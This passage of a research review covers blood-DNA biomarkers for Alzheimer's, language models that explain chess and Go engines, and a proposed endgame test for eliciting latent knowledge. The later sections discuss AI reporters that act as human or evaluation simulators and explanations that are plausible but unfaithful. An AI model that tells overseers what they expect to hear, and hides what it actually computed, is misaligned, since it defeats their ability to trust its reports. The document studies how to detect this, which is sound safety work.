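Fragment length is easy to disturb. According to Liu and colleagues' review, if blood waits too long in a common type of collection tube, white blood cells release their own DNA into the sample. The share of short fragments also changes after a meal, rising at half an hour and falling after two hours. If patients and healthy volunteers gave blood under different conditions, a classifier could learn to detect those conditions instead of the disease.

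As a precaution, Goodfire and Prima Mente replaced each measurement with its rank among the same person's 354 regions. Ranking cancels any change that affects all regions equally, but not one that affects some regions more than others. Extra DNA from white blood cells could cause such an uneven change, because some of the 11 measurements come from regions chosen for their relevance to immune cells.

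Patients and healthy people in the Oxford study were well matched for age and sex. The OPTIMA participants differed from them in age, in how doctors had diagnosed the disease and possibly in how laboratories had handled the samples. A quirk of the Oxford samples would probably not have helped the classifier with the OPTIMA samples, so its success with them is some evidence that it did not rely on such a quirk. But it could still have relied on a difference between patients and healthy people that existed in both studies, such as the time of day when they gave blood.

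Age is hard to rule out. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which age had little effect on the overall distribution of lengths, but finer analysis has found age-related changes in particular regions.

The length classifier failed to detect Parkinson's disease, with an AUC of 0.51. This counts against it responding to brain disease in general, or to being a patient. It is weaker evidence against an effect of sample handling, because the Parkinson's samples may have been handled differently.

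The researchers say fragment length may reflect either the disease or a confounder. Their companies have a commercial interest in the result. Prima Mente is developing diagnostic tests, and Goodfire presents the project as a customer story. *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, Goodfire's article, says experimental validation is under way. The trade magazine GEN reports that Pleiades had an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease and that a study at 15 British sites is using the model. The 89% figure is for the full model, so it doesn't show whether the explanation based on fragment length is correct.

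No independent group seems to have tested the length classifier on new patients. Pleiades' training data are proprietary, but another laboratory could compute the 11 measurements from its own blood samples without them if it knew the regions and weights.

### What a simple classifier can establish

Yamashita's formula for the retina and the fragment-length classifier happen to have the same AUC, 0.78. Each shows that a few measurable quantities are enough to reach that accuracy in the people tested, but not that the large model uses those quantities.

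In a study of people on the Japanese island of Kumejima, those with more typically male retinal measurements also tended to have longer eyes, even among people of the same sex. A formula based on vessel angles could therefore predict sex well even if a network responded only to some other effect of eye length. Similarly, Goodfire and Prima Mente scored their classifier against diagnoses, so it could score well without agreeing with Pleiades about individual patients or making the same mistakes.

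To show that a model relies on a cue, researchers have to examine the model itself. The gradients provide some evidence for Pleiades, and the grey squares provide some for the retinal network, though only about the cue's location. A more direct test would change only the cue. Researchers could edit the vessel angles in a photograph, or shorten the DNA sequences before giving them to Pleiades, and see whether the prediction changes as expected.

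Even a successful test of this kind would not show that Alzheimer's disease changes how DNA breaks up. If patients' samples had sat longer in the tube, Pleiades could rely on fragment length and be right about nearly every patient in the study. To rule that out, researchers would have to collect and process blood from patients and healthy people in the same way, without laboratory staff knowing which samples came from patients.

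## Language models attached to chess engines

AlphaZero and retinal networks have no part that produces sentences, so people cannot question them about what they have detected. In 2026 several groups connected language models to game engines, and two of the resulting systems use the engine's activations to answer in words. Both write fluently and one plays very well, but it is much less certain that their answers describe what the engine has computed.

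### Why engines had no reporter

AlphaZero trains on moves and results, not on text, and being able to describe its plans would not help it win more games. Bhaskar and colleagues add that engines are small compared with language models, and that getting an engine to write text would require a different architecture and training objective.

Adding text to the training data would not easily solve this. Most commentary on chess and Go comes from people, who are weaker than the engines. A network trained to imitate commentators learns to write what a commentator would believe, which makes it a human simulator. It would fail in positions like the one with Qc1, where strong players miss the point. Commentary is also scarce. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* gathered 100,000 comments on Go positions, but used KataGo to annotate more than 10 million positions with moves and win rates.

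An easier approach is to give a separate language model the engine's move and score and ask it to explain the move. But many explanations fit the same move and score, and the language model can invent one that sounds right. If it receives nothing else from the engine, it cannot determine why the engine chose the move.

The earliest systems commented on moves that someone had already chosen. In 2018 Jhamtani and colleagues trained a model on comments from an online chess forum, and in 2019 Zang and colleagues connected a commentary generator to a neural engine. In 2022 Lee and colleagues combined a language model with a conventional engine's analysis. In 2025 Kim and colleagues used probes to extract human concepts from Leela and passed them to a language model. Bhaskar and colleagues, who trace this history, say that newer systems also choose the moves they explain, but that weak play has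 limited the value of their explanations.

### QUEEN, a language model that reads Leela

In October 2026 Bhaskar and colleagues, at Princeton, described a system called QUEEN. It joins a recent Leela network with 240 million parameters to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters and little or no chess training. Sixteen new layers connect the two. Each one adjusts the language model's activations **h** using the activations **e** from one layer of Leela:

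**h** → **h** + tanh(α) · attention(**h**, **e**)

The attention step picks out information from the squares that matter for the next word. The number α starts at zero, so the new layers add nothing at first, and their contribution grows gradually during training. Early layers of Leela feed early layers of the language model, and later layers feed later ones, so the language model can use Leela's intermediate results as well as its final ones.

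The researchers first froze both networks and trained only the new layers, along with special tokens for pieces and squares. They used four sets of questions, each harder than the last, and a program computed all the answers:

| What the questions cover | Example | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces on the board now | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Moves available now | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
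| Pieces after one to eight given moves | After the bishop goes to h4, which pieces are on the fourth rank? | 99.97% |
| Moves available after the given moves | After a pawn goes to e4, which pieces attack or defend d5? | 96.07% |

Answers like these cannot contain human error. But a patient person could work them all out, and none involves a judgement, such as whether a king is safe.

QUEEN also needed examples of complete explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, wrote them for 15,000 positions. The researchers used Stockfish to remove explanations that recommended an illegal move or one that lowers the expected score by at least 10 percentage points. A model trained on the remaining 8,602 explanations had a rating of 1782.

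### Seven rounds of search and retraining

The next stage adapts the idea behind AlphaZero's training, in which a search improves on the network and the network learns to reproduce the result. In a game, a position *s* is worth as much as the best position *s*′ that the player can reach from it:

*v*(*s*) = max [−*v*(*s*′)]

The minus sign is needed because the opponent moves next. QUEEN applies the same rule to text. The model proposes three promising moves and explains the position after each one. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, which is instructed to add nothing of its own, merges these into a single explanation of the original position. QUEEN then trains on the merged text so that it can write similar explanations without the search.

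Stockfish checks the model's moves. If all three are poor, it replaces the worst with the best move available. If the model makes a mistake in one of the resulting positions, the procedure starts again from that position. The researchers keep a merged explanation only if its main line improves on the model's first attempt, and they replace its numerical evaluation with Stockfish's.

Over seven rounds, the rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. These ratings use the Lichess blitz scale, on which the median grandmaster has 2730. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201. Each figure comes from only 32 games against eight engines, so the standard error could be as large as 80 points. The fall in the fifth round may therefore be chance, but the overall gain of 915 points is far too large to be explained by chance.

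At the start, removing either Leela or the curriculum of questions cut the model's rating to 514, the figure the researchers also give for a model that lost all 32 of its games. On tactical puzzles, the share of first moves that were not mistakes fell from 73.9% to 9.7% without Leela and to 1.3% without the curriculum. The researchers ran these tests before the seven rounds, which might have made up some of the difference. Removing Leela also meant removing the connecting layers and describing the board in text, so the test doesn't isolate the value of Leela's chess knowledge.

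The explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol were less important. In another version, the researchers replaced them with templates that described features from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation. After three rounds, this version was rated 2497 and the original 2346.

### Strong moves and weak concepts

Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN had simply learned to copy Leela's first choice and attach a reason. They used 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were nearly as good as the best one. QUEEN's move differed from Leela's first choice in 53.8% of them and was outside Leela's top five in 14.7%.

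This is good evidence against simple copying. It also makes QUEEN's text harder to treat as a report of Leela's judgement, because in more than half of these positions the text supports a move that Leela ranked lower. But the choice between nearly equal moves can be almost arbitrary, so the figure is weak evidence about positions where one move is clearly best.

QUEEN's explanations include the line of play it predicts. On 1,000 ordinary positions, 97.1% of its first moves were not mistakes, but only 66.6% of its whole lines were free of mistakes. Gemini, the next best, scored 89.0% and 63.0%.

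GPT-5.6 Sol graded the prose, including its own, from 1 to 5. QUEEN and Sol both scored 3.51 for their choice of variations. For conceptual accuracy, such as whether a supposed fork really attacks two pieces, QUEEN scored 2.76, Gemini 3.30 and Sol 3.61. The researchers' sample output contains an error of this kind, describing a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square when Black's knights start on b8 and g8. The researchers suggest that invented motifs can remain after the merging step and pass from one round to the next.

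The grades have weaknesses too. Sol graded its own explanations as well as the others. It had Stockfish's best lines, which help to check a move but don't show whether a piece is well placed. To judge that, Sol had to rely on its own chess ability, and it plays about 600 points below QUEEN.

### What a language model loses by reading text

*Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a language model gains from an engine's activations compared with a written summary of the engine's output. The paper's system, LLAMIA, released in September 2026, connects another Leela network to a Qwen3 language model with up to 14 billion parameters. When the language model queries a position, it receives about 150 tokens of text with the engine's top moves and evaluations, along with 32 vectors that a small network computes from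 the activations in Leela's second-to-last layer.

A second system, LLAMIA-Verb, had the same language model and training but received only the text. The researchers call the difference in performance "verbalization debt". For the 14-billion-parameter models, their main results were:

| Task | Measure | Text only | Text and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a human player's move | Moves matched | 45% | 53% |
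| The same in unusual games, such as those under time pressure | Moves matched | 39% | 49% |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty | Rank correlation | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Rank puzzles by players' votes | Rank correlation | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Explain a move | Overlap with the wording of human comments | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Comment on a whole game | GPT-4o's grade, from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 57% instead of 49% for the unusual games, and 0.67 instead of 0.71 for difficulty, but LLAMIA is well ahead in either case.

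Harini and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from the content of the activations or just from having 32 extra inputs. With vectors from a general encoder of chess positions instead of Leela, the grade for commentary was only 0.29. Replacing 8 of the 32 vectors with ones from unrelated positions during training lowered the correlation with players' votes from 0.52 to 0.38. A version that received the vectors without the text did almost as well as the full system. Information in Leela's activations evidently affects what LLAMIA writes.

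The "debt", though, is the loss from using one particular summary. The researchers attribute much of it to missing information about the probabilities and values of other moves, and a longer text could list those numbers for every legal move. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an engine's knowledge is hard to put into words. It also concerns the language model's input, and LLAMIA still has to turn the activations into sentences for a reader. Bhaskar and colleagues use the same term for a loss in the output, the gap in strength between QUEEN and Leela.

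Twelve players rated at least 1700 compared the two systems' comments on 15 positions. They preferred LLAMIA's in 72.2% of 180 judgements. On a five-point scale, they rated LLAMIA 4.2 for insight and the text-only system 2.5. The players also estimated who was winning. In complex positions, their estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with Stockfish's when they had read LLAMIA's comments, 0.28 when they had read the text-only system's and 0.15 when they had read none.

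That last test is useful because it uses Stockfish, rather than readers' approval, to judge who was right. But it had only five complex positions, and a comment could help just by making clear which side is better. If so, showing readers the engine's score might help as much.

### Learning Go from KataGo's answers

A language model can also learn from an engine without access to its internals. *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, from January 2026, describes LoGos, a Go-playing language model with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Its developers turned KataGo's annotations into short written analyses that list several candidate moves, the likely continuations and the best choice. They trained the model on these analyses, human commentary, and reasoning about subjects such as mathematics. Then they used reinforcement learning, giving higher rewards for moves that KataGo ranked higher and for predicted win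 rates closer to KataGo's.

The larger model's move was among KataGo's candidate moves in 88.6% of 1,000 test positions. A network that imitates the strongest human players scored 87.8%, and a general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 34.3%. Learning from the written analyses helped a smaller model reach 88%, whereas one that first learned only to name the next move stayed below 50% even after reinforcement learning.

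Strong amateurs then checked 226 of LoGos's responses and judged the move correct in 218. Of those 218, they judged the explanation correct in 121, ambiguous in 60 and wrong in 37. The ambiguous explanations included phrases such as "establishing strong positional influence", which fit almost any opening. The final stage of training had rewarded moves and win rates, and did not penalise a bad explanation of a good move.

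LoGos has no access to KataGo's activations, so it can't report KataGo's internal state. When it explains a position correctly, it solves the position independently, using what it learned from KataGo's answers.

### Whether an idea carries over to new positions

A comment on one position can be true without explaining anything. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (October 2026), Press and Golubev tested whether the idea in an explanation applies to other positions. They had Stockfish continue the game from 100 positions, once after its best move and once after a weaker one. They then gave a language model four boards from each group and asked it to write a small program that returned "true" for boards after the best move and "false" for the others.

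They then ran the program on 24 new boards. Eight followed the good move and kept the advantage, eight followed the weaker move, and eight followed the good move but lost the advantage through a later error. The score is the lowest of the three accuracies:

score = min(*a*_good, *a*_weak, *a*_error)

The last group rules out accidental differences. "Black has a pawn on d6" might separate the first two groups perfectly, but the pawn is still there after the later error, so the idea scores zero. Several leading models gave answers of this kind when asked directly. One, from Claude Opus 5, required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook.

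Press and Golubev propose a method called BinProp, which collects general ideas before looking at any particular move. A language model suggests 100 ideas in turn, and a program tests each on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. The usefulness of an idea *f* is the difference in how often it is true:

Δ(*f*) = *P*(*f* is true | winning) − *P*(*f* is true | losing)

Being ahead in material, for example, is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its Δ is 0.56. The program keeps ideas whose Δ is above 0.01 and that don't overlap too much with better ones. To explain a move, BinProp picks the ideas with the best combination of Δ and fit to the boards in question, and a language model puts them into ordinary prose.

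The average score of eight language models rose from 0.079 with direct questions to 0.235 with BinProp. Claude Fable 5 improved most, from 0.031 to 0.296. It scored 0.051 with Kim and colleagues' earlier method, which gives the language model the five most relevant of 21 concepts from Leela. BinProp also raised all eight models' scores on Go. Fable 5's rose from 0.159 to 0.314.

All these scores are low. A program that gave an unrelated, random answer for each board would average about 0.35, higher than any of the eight models with BinProp on chess. Random answers score higher without explaining more, because they are half right in every group. A real feature, such as a missing bishop, tends to stay the same across related boards, so it often fails one group completely. The score is therefore better for comparing two chess ideas than for judging how much either one explains.

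The best-scoring ideas aren't always simple. Of Fable 5's 20 ideas, 19 combined several concepts. One of them could be true because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced pawn or an attack on the king. Such an idea may separate good positions from bad ones without giving a player one clear thing to learn.

Fifteen titled players, none of them a grandmaster, compared explanations written with and without BinProp. They preferred the ones written with BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the data are compatible with no preference. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. On questions where the players agreed unanimously, the preference for BinProp rose to 74.6%, but the confidence interval for that figure also includes 50%.

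BinProp uses Stockfish's evaluations but does not use any engine's activations. Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether the idea matches the engine's internal reasoning.

### Hiding the move

*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, September 2026) tests whether an explanation contains enough information to identify the move it defends. Parfenova had language models without engines solve and explain 200 endgame puzzles, then removed the move and other direct clues from each explanation. She gave the remaining text and the position to a second model, the decoder, which had to guess the move.

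Most of the analysis concerns GPT-4.1-mini, an older model that plays chess poorly. When it also served as the decoder, it recovered the move it had originally chosen in 38–40% of cases, but the correct solution in only 6–9%. The explanations therefore fitted the chosen move much better than the correct one. However, the model might have chosen the same move again from the position alone, and Parfenova ran the test without explanations only on other decoders.

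Those decoders, given 50 of the puzzles, found little in the explanations once the move was hidden:

| What the decoder received | Llama 3.3 recovered the move | Qwen3 recovered the move |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation with the move hidden | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

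The small gains from the hidden-move explanations could be due to chance. The decoders were also weak at chess and often failed to return a readable move, so a stronger decoder might extract more information from the same text.

In another test, Parfenova had a language model rank every legal move. For two of the three styles of explanation, irrelevant text from a different puzzle reduced how often the correct move was in the top three, by 16 and 18 percentage points. In rook endings, explanations that mentioned a relevant theme were easier to match to the chosen move (52% against 40%), but the move was correct less often (9% against 14%).

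QUEEN's moves are far better than GPT-4.1-mini's, so these figures can't be applied to it, but the same test could be used. An explanation that fails the test may be too general to show why one move was chosen over another. An explanation that passes identifies the move, but the reason it gives could still be invented.

### What the training signals could check

QUEEN, LLAMIA and LoGos learned from a mixture of engines, programs, people and other language models. BinProp involves no training, but it still needs some basis for selecting ideas.

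| System | Signals from an engine or program | Signals from people or language models | Uses an engine's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | Computed answers about the board; Stockfish's checks on moves and lines; Stockfish's scores | First explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol; merged explanations from Qwen | Yes |
| LLAMIA | Leela's moves and evaluations, used to train the connection | Human players' moves; puzzle ratings and votes; GPT-4o's grades for comments | Yes |
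| LoGos | KataGo's moves, continuations and win rates | Human commentary; general reasoning examples | No |
| BinProp | Stockfish's evaluations of positions | Ideas suggested by a language model | No |

QUEEN depends least on what people believe about chess. Its answers about the board are correct by the rules, and Stockfish evaluates moves far better than any person. But these signals apply to moves, lines and numbers, and none of them checked whether a sentence such as "the knight is badly placed" was true or compared it with Leela's activations.

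A language model might detect from Leela's activations that a king is in danger and say so. It might instead use the activations only to find a good move, then write what commentators usually write about such moves. Both methods would recommend the same moves and pass the same checks, and readers might even prefer the second method's commentary. The language model in QUEEN could also be solving positions partly on its own after seven rounds of training on analysis, which gave it many chances to learn chess.

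The curriculum can't distinguish these possibilities, because they all give the same answers to questions about where the pieces are. The Alignment Research Center described this difficulty.

LLAMIA's training favours human simulation more strongly. Its rewards for predicting moves, difficulty and votes all come from human behaviour. For whole games, GPT-4o graded LLAMIA's commentary against the transcript of a popular chess YouTuber, although GPT-4o also had Leela's best lines. LLAMIA's success at predicting players' votes shows that it can use Leela's activations to predict how people will react to a position, which a good human simulator needs to do.

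### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it describes what led to the choice. Parfenova cites earlier research in which language models justified their answers after the fact without mentioning what had influenced them. Playing strength, expert preference and grades from GPT-4o can all improve without the explanations becoming more faithful.

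A language model attached to an engine, such as QUEEN, might accurately describe why it recommends a move and still misdescribe what Leela's network represents. A chess student may not care, as long as the advice is sound. Someone who wants to use the language model to find out what Leela knows needs explanations that are faithful to Leela's network. To test for this, they would need questions on which Leela's state, the truth and human opinion differ.

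In Bhaskar and colleagues' sample position, QUEEN and the version trained on Stockfish templates, which read the same Leela network, both recommend moving the queen to c2, but they give different reasons. QUEEN recommends the move as preparation for connecting the rooks, and continues by putting a rook on the d-file. The other version recommends it partly because it avoids committing a rook to the d-file too early. A move can have several good points, so both explanations may be reasonable advice. But if Leela's network favours the move for some other reason, nothing in either system's training would have corrected the explanation.

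## How a board-game test could tell a truthful reporter from a human simulator

A reader of Christiano and colleagues' report on eliciting latent knowledge asked whether researchers could try out the problem on AlphaZero by training a version that could also explain why it chose a move or how it valued a position. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that this would be a good model for many parts of the problem, and he described most of what a test would need. Nobody appears to have published such a test, although QUEEN and LLAMIA show that a language model can read an engine's activations.

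### Christiano's conditions

In the simplest version, researchers train one system to play Go and, using answers from people, to answer questions about the board. They want it to answer correctly whenever it knows the answer, even if no person could check.

Christiano wanted the judges to be much weaker than the engine, because people may one day have to supervise systems far ahead of them. He suggested amateurs of about 10 kyu, a casual club level, or even weaker. But the judges must know the game. AlphaZero may have no knowledge that would make sense to someone who has never played Go, and teaching that person the game is a different task. The reader had also suggested banning human explanations to make the problem harder. Christiano disagreed, because people's answers and explanations are what tie a word such as "alive" to its meaning.

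He limited the questions to facts about the board. He didn't expect the system to say why it chose a move, and he doubted that it could reveal whether someone had sabotaged the engine. He also set the tree search aside and considered a single evaluation by the network. This makes a useful test only if that evaluation is much better than the judges' own.

An amateur might be able to answer some questions without a reporter, by running a program for longer or by listening to two AI systems argue over the answer move by move. Christiano allowed such methods but was most interested in questions where they fail.

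He also warned that board games may not have much latent structure. In the story of the diamond and the thief, the camera doesn't show the theft, so the predictor has to represent something that the judges can't see. In Go and chess everyone sees the whole board, so a judge who gets a question wrong has failed to work out what follows from the position. A reporter could therefore answer well by learning the game, without reading anything from the engine.

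### Training on easy endgames

Chess endgames suit these conditions, and endgame databases supply the correct answers. The question could be "Can White force a win?" Suppose White has a king, a bishop that moves on dark squares and a pawn on the a-file. Black has only a king, on a8, where the pawn would promote. The position is a draw, because a8 is a light square, so the bishop can never attack it and White can't drive the king out of the corner. Many amateurs would say that White wins, because White is a bishop and a pawn ahead.

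Researchers could take a strong network, such as Leela's, and keep its weights fixed. They would ask amateurs about many positions and select only those where the amateurs are confident and agree with one another, such as those where White is a queen ahead. They would then train a small reporter to give the same answers from the network's activations. They could check the training answers against the database to count how many were wrong.

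On these easy positions, three kinds of reporter would give the same answers. A direct translator reads the network's assessment, a human simulator might compare material as an amateur would, and an independent solver works out the result. The researchers would then ask about harder positions, where the answers differ. These positions should include wins that take dozens of moves, so that nobody can settle the question by showing the amateur a short line of play.

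The reporter should probably not be a language model, at least at first. A language model may have been trained on a chess book that discusses the bishop and the a-pawn, so it could answer correctly without using Leela's activations.

Christiano described another way to divide the questions in an earlier post, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. Researchers would train a model to answer a few kinds of question correctly, then test whether it also answers truthfully on a kind they left out. His main example was a language model answering questions about French sentences, but he also suggested using a Go program that answers questions such as whether a group is alive.

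He guessed that rewarding correct answers on two kinds of question would not be enough to make a model answer truthfully on a third. He thought success much more likely if people also rewarded plausible answers on the third kind. Only models that tell the truth or bluff convincingly would then remain, and telling the truth everywhere might be easier to learn. In chess, the third kind could be whether a position is a mutual zugzwang, which people can check in a database by comparing the results with each side to move.

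### Reading the engine's belief

The researchers also need to know what the engine itself "believes" about each position. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a definition that helps here. An answer *y* is honest if the agent's own model of the world rates it at least as probable as any other answer *y*′:

*P*(*y* | what the agent observes) ≥ *P*(*y*′ | what the agent observes)

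An honest answer can be false, because the agent may be mistaken. The honest answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" if the agent assigns "yes" a probability above 50%. Leela's value output includes a probability that White will win, so the researchers could count any probability above 50% as a belief that White can force a win.

This is only an approximation, because the value predicts how a game between engines will end, and an engine may fail to win a position that perfect play would win. Researchers could exclude positions where the probability is close to 50%. They would also need to decide in advance which of Leela's outputs counts as its belief, since its policy and value sometimes favour different moves.

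A reporter that receives the value output only has to turn a number into "yes" or "no". To make the task harder, researchers could give it only activations from the middle of the network. They could also ask about something for which Leela has no output, such as whether a king is safe, but they would then need a probe to find out whether Leela represents the king as safe, and they would have no database to check the answers against. Who wins is easy to score partly because the engine already outputs an answer, which bears out Christiano's worry about latent structure.

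### A thousand endgames

Suppose the researchers test the reporter on 1,000 positions. The engine and the amateur are both right on 690, only the engine is right on 260, only the amateur is right on 10, and neither is right on 40. A perfect example of each kind of reporter would give these results:

| Who is right | Positions | Direct translator | Human simulator | Independent solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
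| Both | 690 | Right | Right | Right |
| Only the engine | 260 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Only the amateur | 10 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Neither | 40 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Total right | 1,000 | 950 | 700 | 1,000 |

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers on the 270 positions where the engine and the amateur disagree. Positions where the engine and the amateur are both wrong are not among these, because there are only two possible answers and both must have chosen the same one. The direct translator and the independent solver give different answers on the 50 positions where the engine is wrong, because only the direct translator repeats the engine's mistakes.

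Without the database, nobody would know which 50 positions the engine had got wrong. If the researchers used the engine's answers as the key, the direct translator would score 1,000 and the independent solver 950, because the solver's 50 corrections would count as errors. An engine from the same family would be a poor substitute for the database, since related engines can misjudge the same positions, as Go engines did with rings of stones.

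The database alone is not enough either. A reporter that scores 950 could be a direct translator, or an independent solver that made 50 mistakes of its own. If those mistakes were random, the solver would agree with the engine on about 905 positions, while the translator would agree on all 1,000. The researchers can see this difference only if they know the engine's belief about each position.

A real reporter may also be a mixture. Suppose it acts as a direct translator on a share *t* of positions, as a human simulator on a share *h* and as an independent solver on a share *s*, with the three shares adding up to 1. Its expected accuracy would then be:

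where only the engine is right: *t* + *s*

where only the amateur is right: *h* + *s*

where neither is right: *s*

If the reporter is right on 182 of the 260 positions where only the engine is right (70%) and on 8 of the 40 where neither is (20%), then *s* is 0.2, *t* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.3. With so few positions, the 95% confidence interval for *t* is about 0.36 to 0.64. Having 400 positions where neither is right, instead of 40, would halve the interval's width.

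Such positions shouldn't be hard to find with a database. Even Leela's strong network, playing without search, chose a wrong move in about 47,000 of the four-piece positions that Haque and colleagues tested.

The calculation assumes that the three shares are the same in every group. A real solver would probably do worse on positions that both the engine and the amateur get wrong, and the researchers would then mistake some of its solving for translation. The positions that only the amateur gets right provide a check, because only a direct translator would get them wrong. Ten such positions are too few, so the researchers should look for more of these too.

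### Networks that imitate amateurs

Some chess networks are human simulators by design. The first version of Maia, from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), has a network based on AlphaZero's, but it was trained to predict the moves people played rather than to find the best ones. Tree search tends to make such predictions worse, so Maia does not use it.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe the newest version, Maia-3. It learned from blitz games, in which players have only a few minutes each, on the site Lichess. The researchers resampled the games so that all levels of skill were equally represented. Maia-3 receives the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. On 884,049 positions from other games, it and earlier systems predicted the move a person played this often:

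| System | Parameters | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Original Maia | 92 million | 51.6% |

No system could reach 100%, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

Whether Maia makes the mistakes that people make also matters for the test. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared the moves that Maia and Leela recommended in games where they played as a team. Maia preferred captures and checks, a known human bias. The results were mixed for biases related to the geometry of the board, but Maia seemed to show most of the human biases examined.

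Maia chooses moves and doesn't answer questions, so the researchers would have to adapt either Maia or the questions. They could ask which of two moves keeps the win, and check which one Maia predicts a person would play. They could also train Maia further on the amateurs' recorded answers. Maia's prediction of a game's result is less suitable, because White may fail to win even when two beginners both believe White is winning.

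The researchers could then use Maia to check the scoring method, which would be flawed if it failed to identify Maia as a human simulator. They could also use Maia to search millions of endgames for positions where an amateur would probably disagree with Leela, and then test real amateurs on those positions.

The rating input allows a further comparison. Maia-3 represents a rating *k* as a point on a line between two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000:

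**e**(*k*) = ((5000 − *k*)/5000) **e**(weak) + (*k*/5000) **e**(strong)

Litman varied this input. If a reporter trained by amateurs rated 1200 made mistakes that matched Maia's at 1200 better than Maia's at other ratings, that would be good evidence that the reporter had learned to simulate its judges.

Maia is less reliable as a stand-in for elite players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) gave a second network both Maia-3's predictions and Stockfish's evaluations. For blitz players rated above 3000, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1%, which suggests that these players calculate in ways that Maia misses. The data are also less trustworthy at that level, since accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules made up 76–98% of the samples above 3000 before filtering, but almost none of those at club level. This is another reason to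 use amateurs as judges.

KataGo has a similar network for Go. Carlson describes it as predicting human moves based on the player's strength and the era of the game.

### When weak models teach strong ones

Before any reporter for a game engine existed, OpenAI had studied the same worry using chess puzzles. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human judge with a small language model. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

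recovered share = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (student's accuracy when trained on correct answers − supervisor's accuracy)

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0, and one that did as well as if it had learned from correct answers would score 1.

The models, from the GPT-4 family, had to name the first move of puzzles from Lichess. The student could recover more than 40% of the gap when its supervisor was only slightly weaker, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share, the reverse of what happened on ordinary language tasks.

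Training in stages helped on chess. The smallest model produced labels to train a somewhat larger one, which did the same for the next, and so on up to the largest. This worked because students learned well from teachers only slightly smaller than themselves. The method helped only slightly on language tasks and did not help at all with predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

On language tasks, Burns and colleagues got better results by instead rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Of the methods that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tried, only a version of this one showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

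Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, although on language tasks larger students copied fewer. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why people supervising a superhuman model might get worse results. The students had been trained on a great deal of human text, which already contained examples of good performance on many of the tasks. A future model would also probably have learned a lot about human behaviour, which could make its human supervisors easier to imitate than a small language model.

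A reporter for Leela would avoid the first problem, because engines of this type learn from their own games. The second problem would remain and might be worse, because Leela's training does not reward learning how amateurs think. A reporter that saw only Leela's activations might become a direct translator only because human simulation was too hard. A fairer test would also give it Maia's activations, so that both strategies were easy to learn.

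### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues published theorems about what feedback alone can guarantee. They define an "evaluation simulator" as an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator believes to be true. A human simulator is one example. They call an agent "robustly capable" if it earns the highest possible expected reward no matter how the situation changes.

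One theorem covers an evaluator who is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, because both get perfect scores in training.

Another covers the case where an evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, which makes every robustly capable agent an evaluation simulator. Suppose the amateurs misjudge 5% of the training positions, always for the same reason, and the engine judges them correctly. A human simulator would match all the amateurs' answers and a direct translator only 95%, so training would favour the simulator. Maia's success suggests that amateurs' mistakes are at least partly learnable. The researchers could train one reporter on all the answers and another on only the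 reliable ones, then compare the share of simulation in each.

The theorems therefore show that matching its judges' correct answers doesn't prove a reporter is honest. If the judges make learnable mistakes in training, the result holds for every robustly capable agent, so an honest reporter would have to give up some reward. If the judges are always right in training, the result is weaker. It doesn't show how likely training is to produce a simulator, and it doesn't apply to a method that isn't indifferent, such as one that favours simple reporters or rewards them for using particular activations. Real training is never quite indifferent, because it finds some solutions more easily than others. The endgame test would measure which solution it finds.

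The theorems also don't describe chess exactly. Friedl and colleagues assume that everyone makes the best possible use of their model of the world, and ignore differences in computing power or logical skill. An amateur who knew the rules and used them perfectly would never misjudge an endgame, so real amateurs' misjudgements come entirely from limits that the theorems leave out. But the theorems rest on a more general result, and the reasoning behind it does apply to chess. That result requires two goals that reward the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere.

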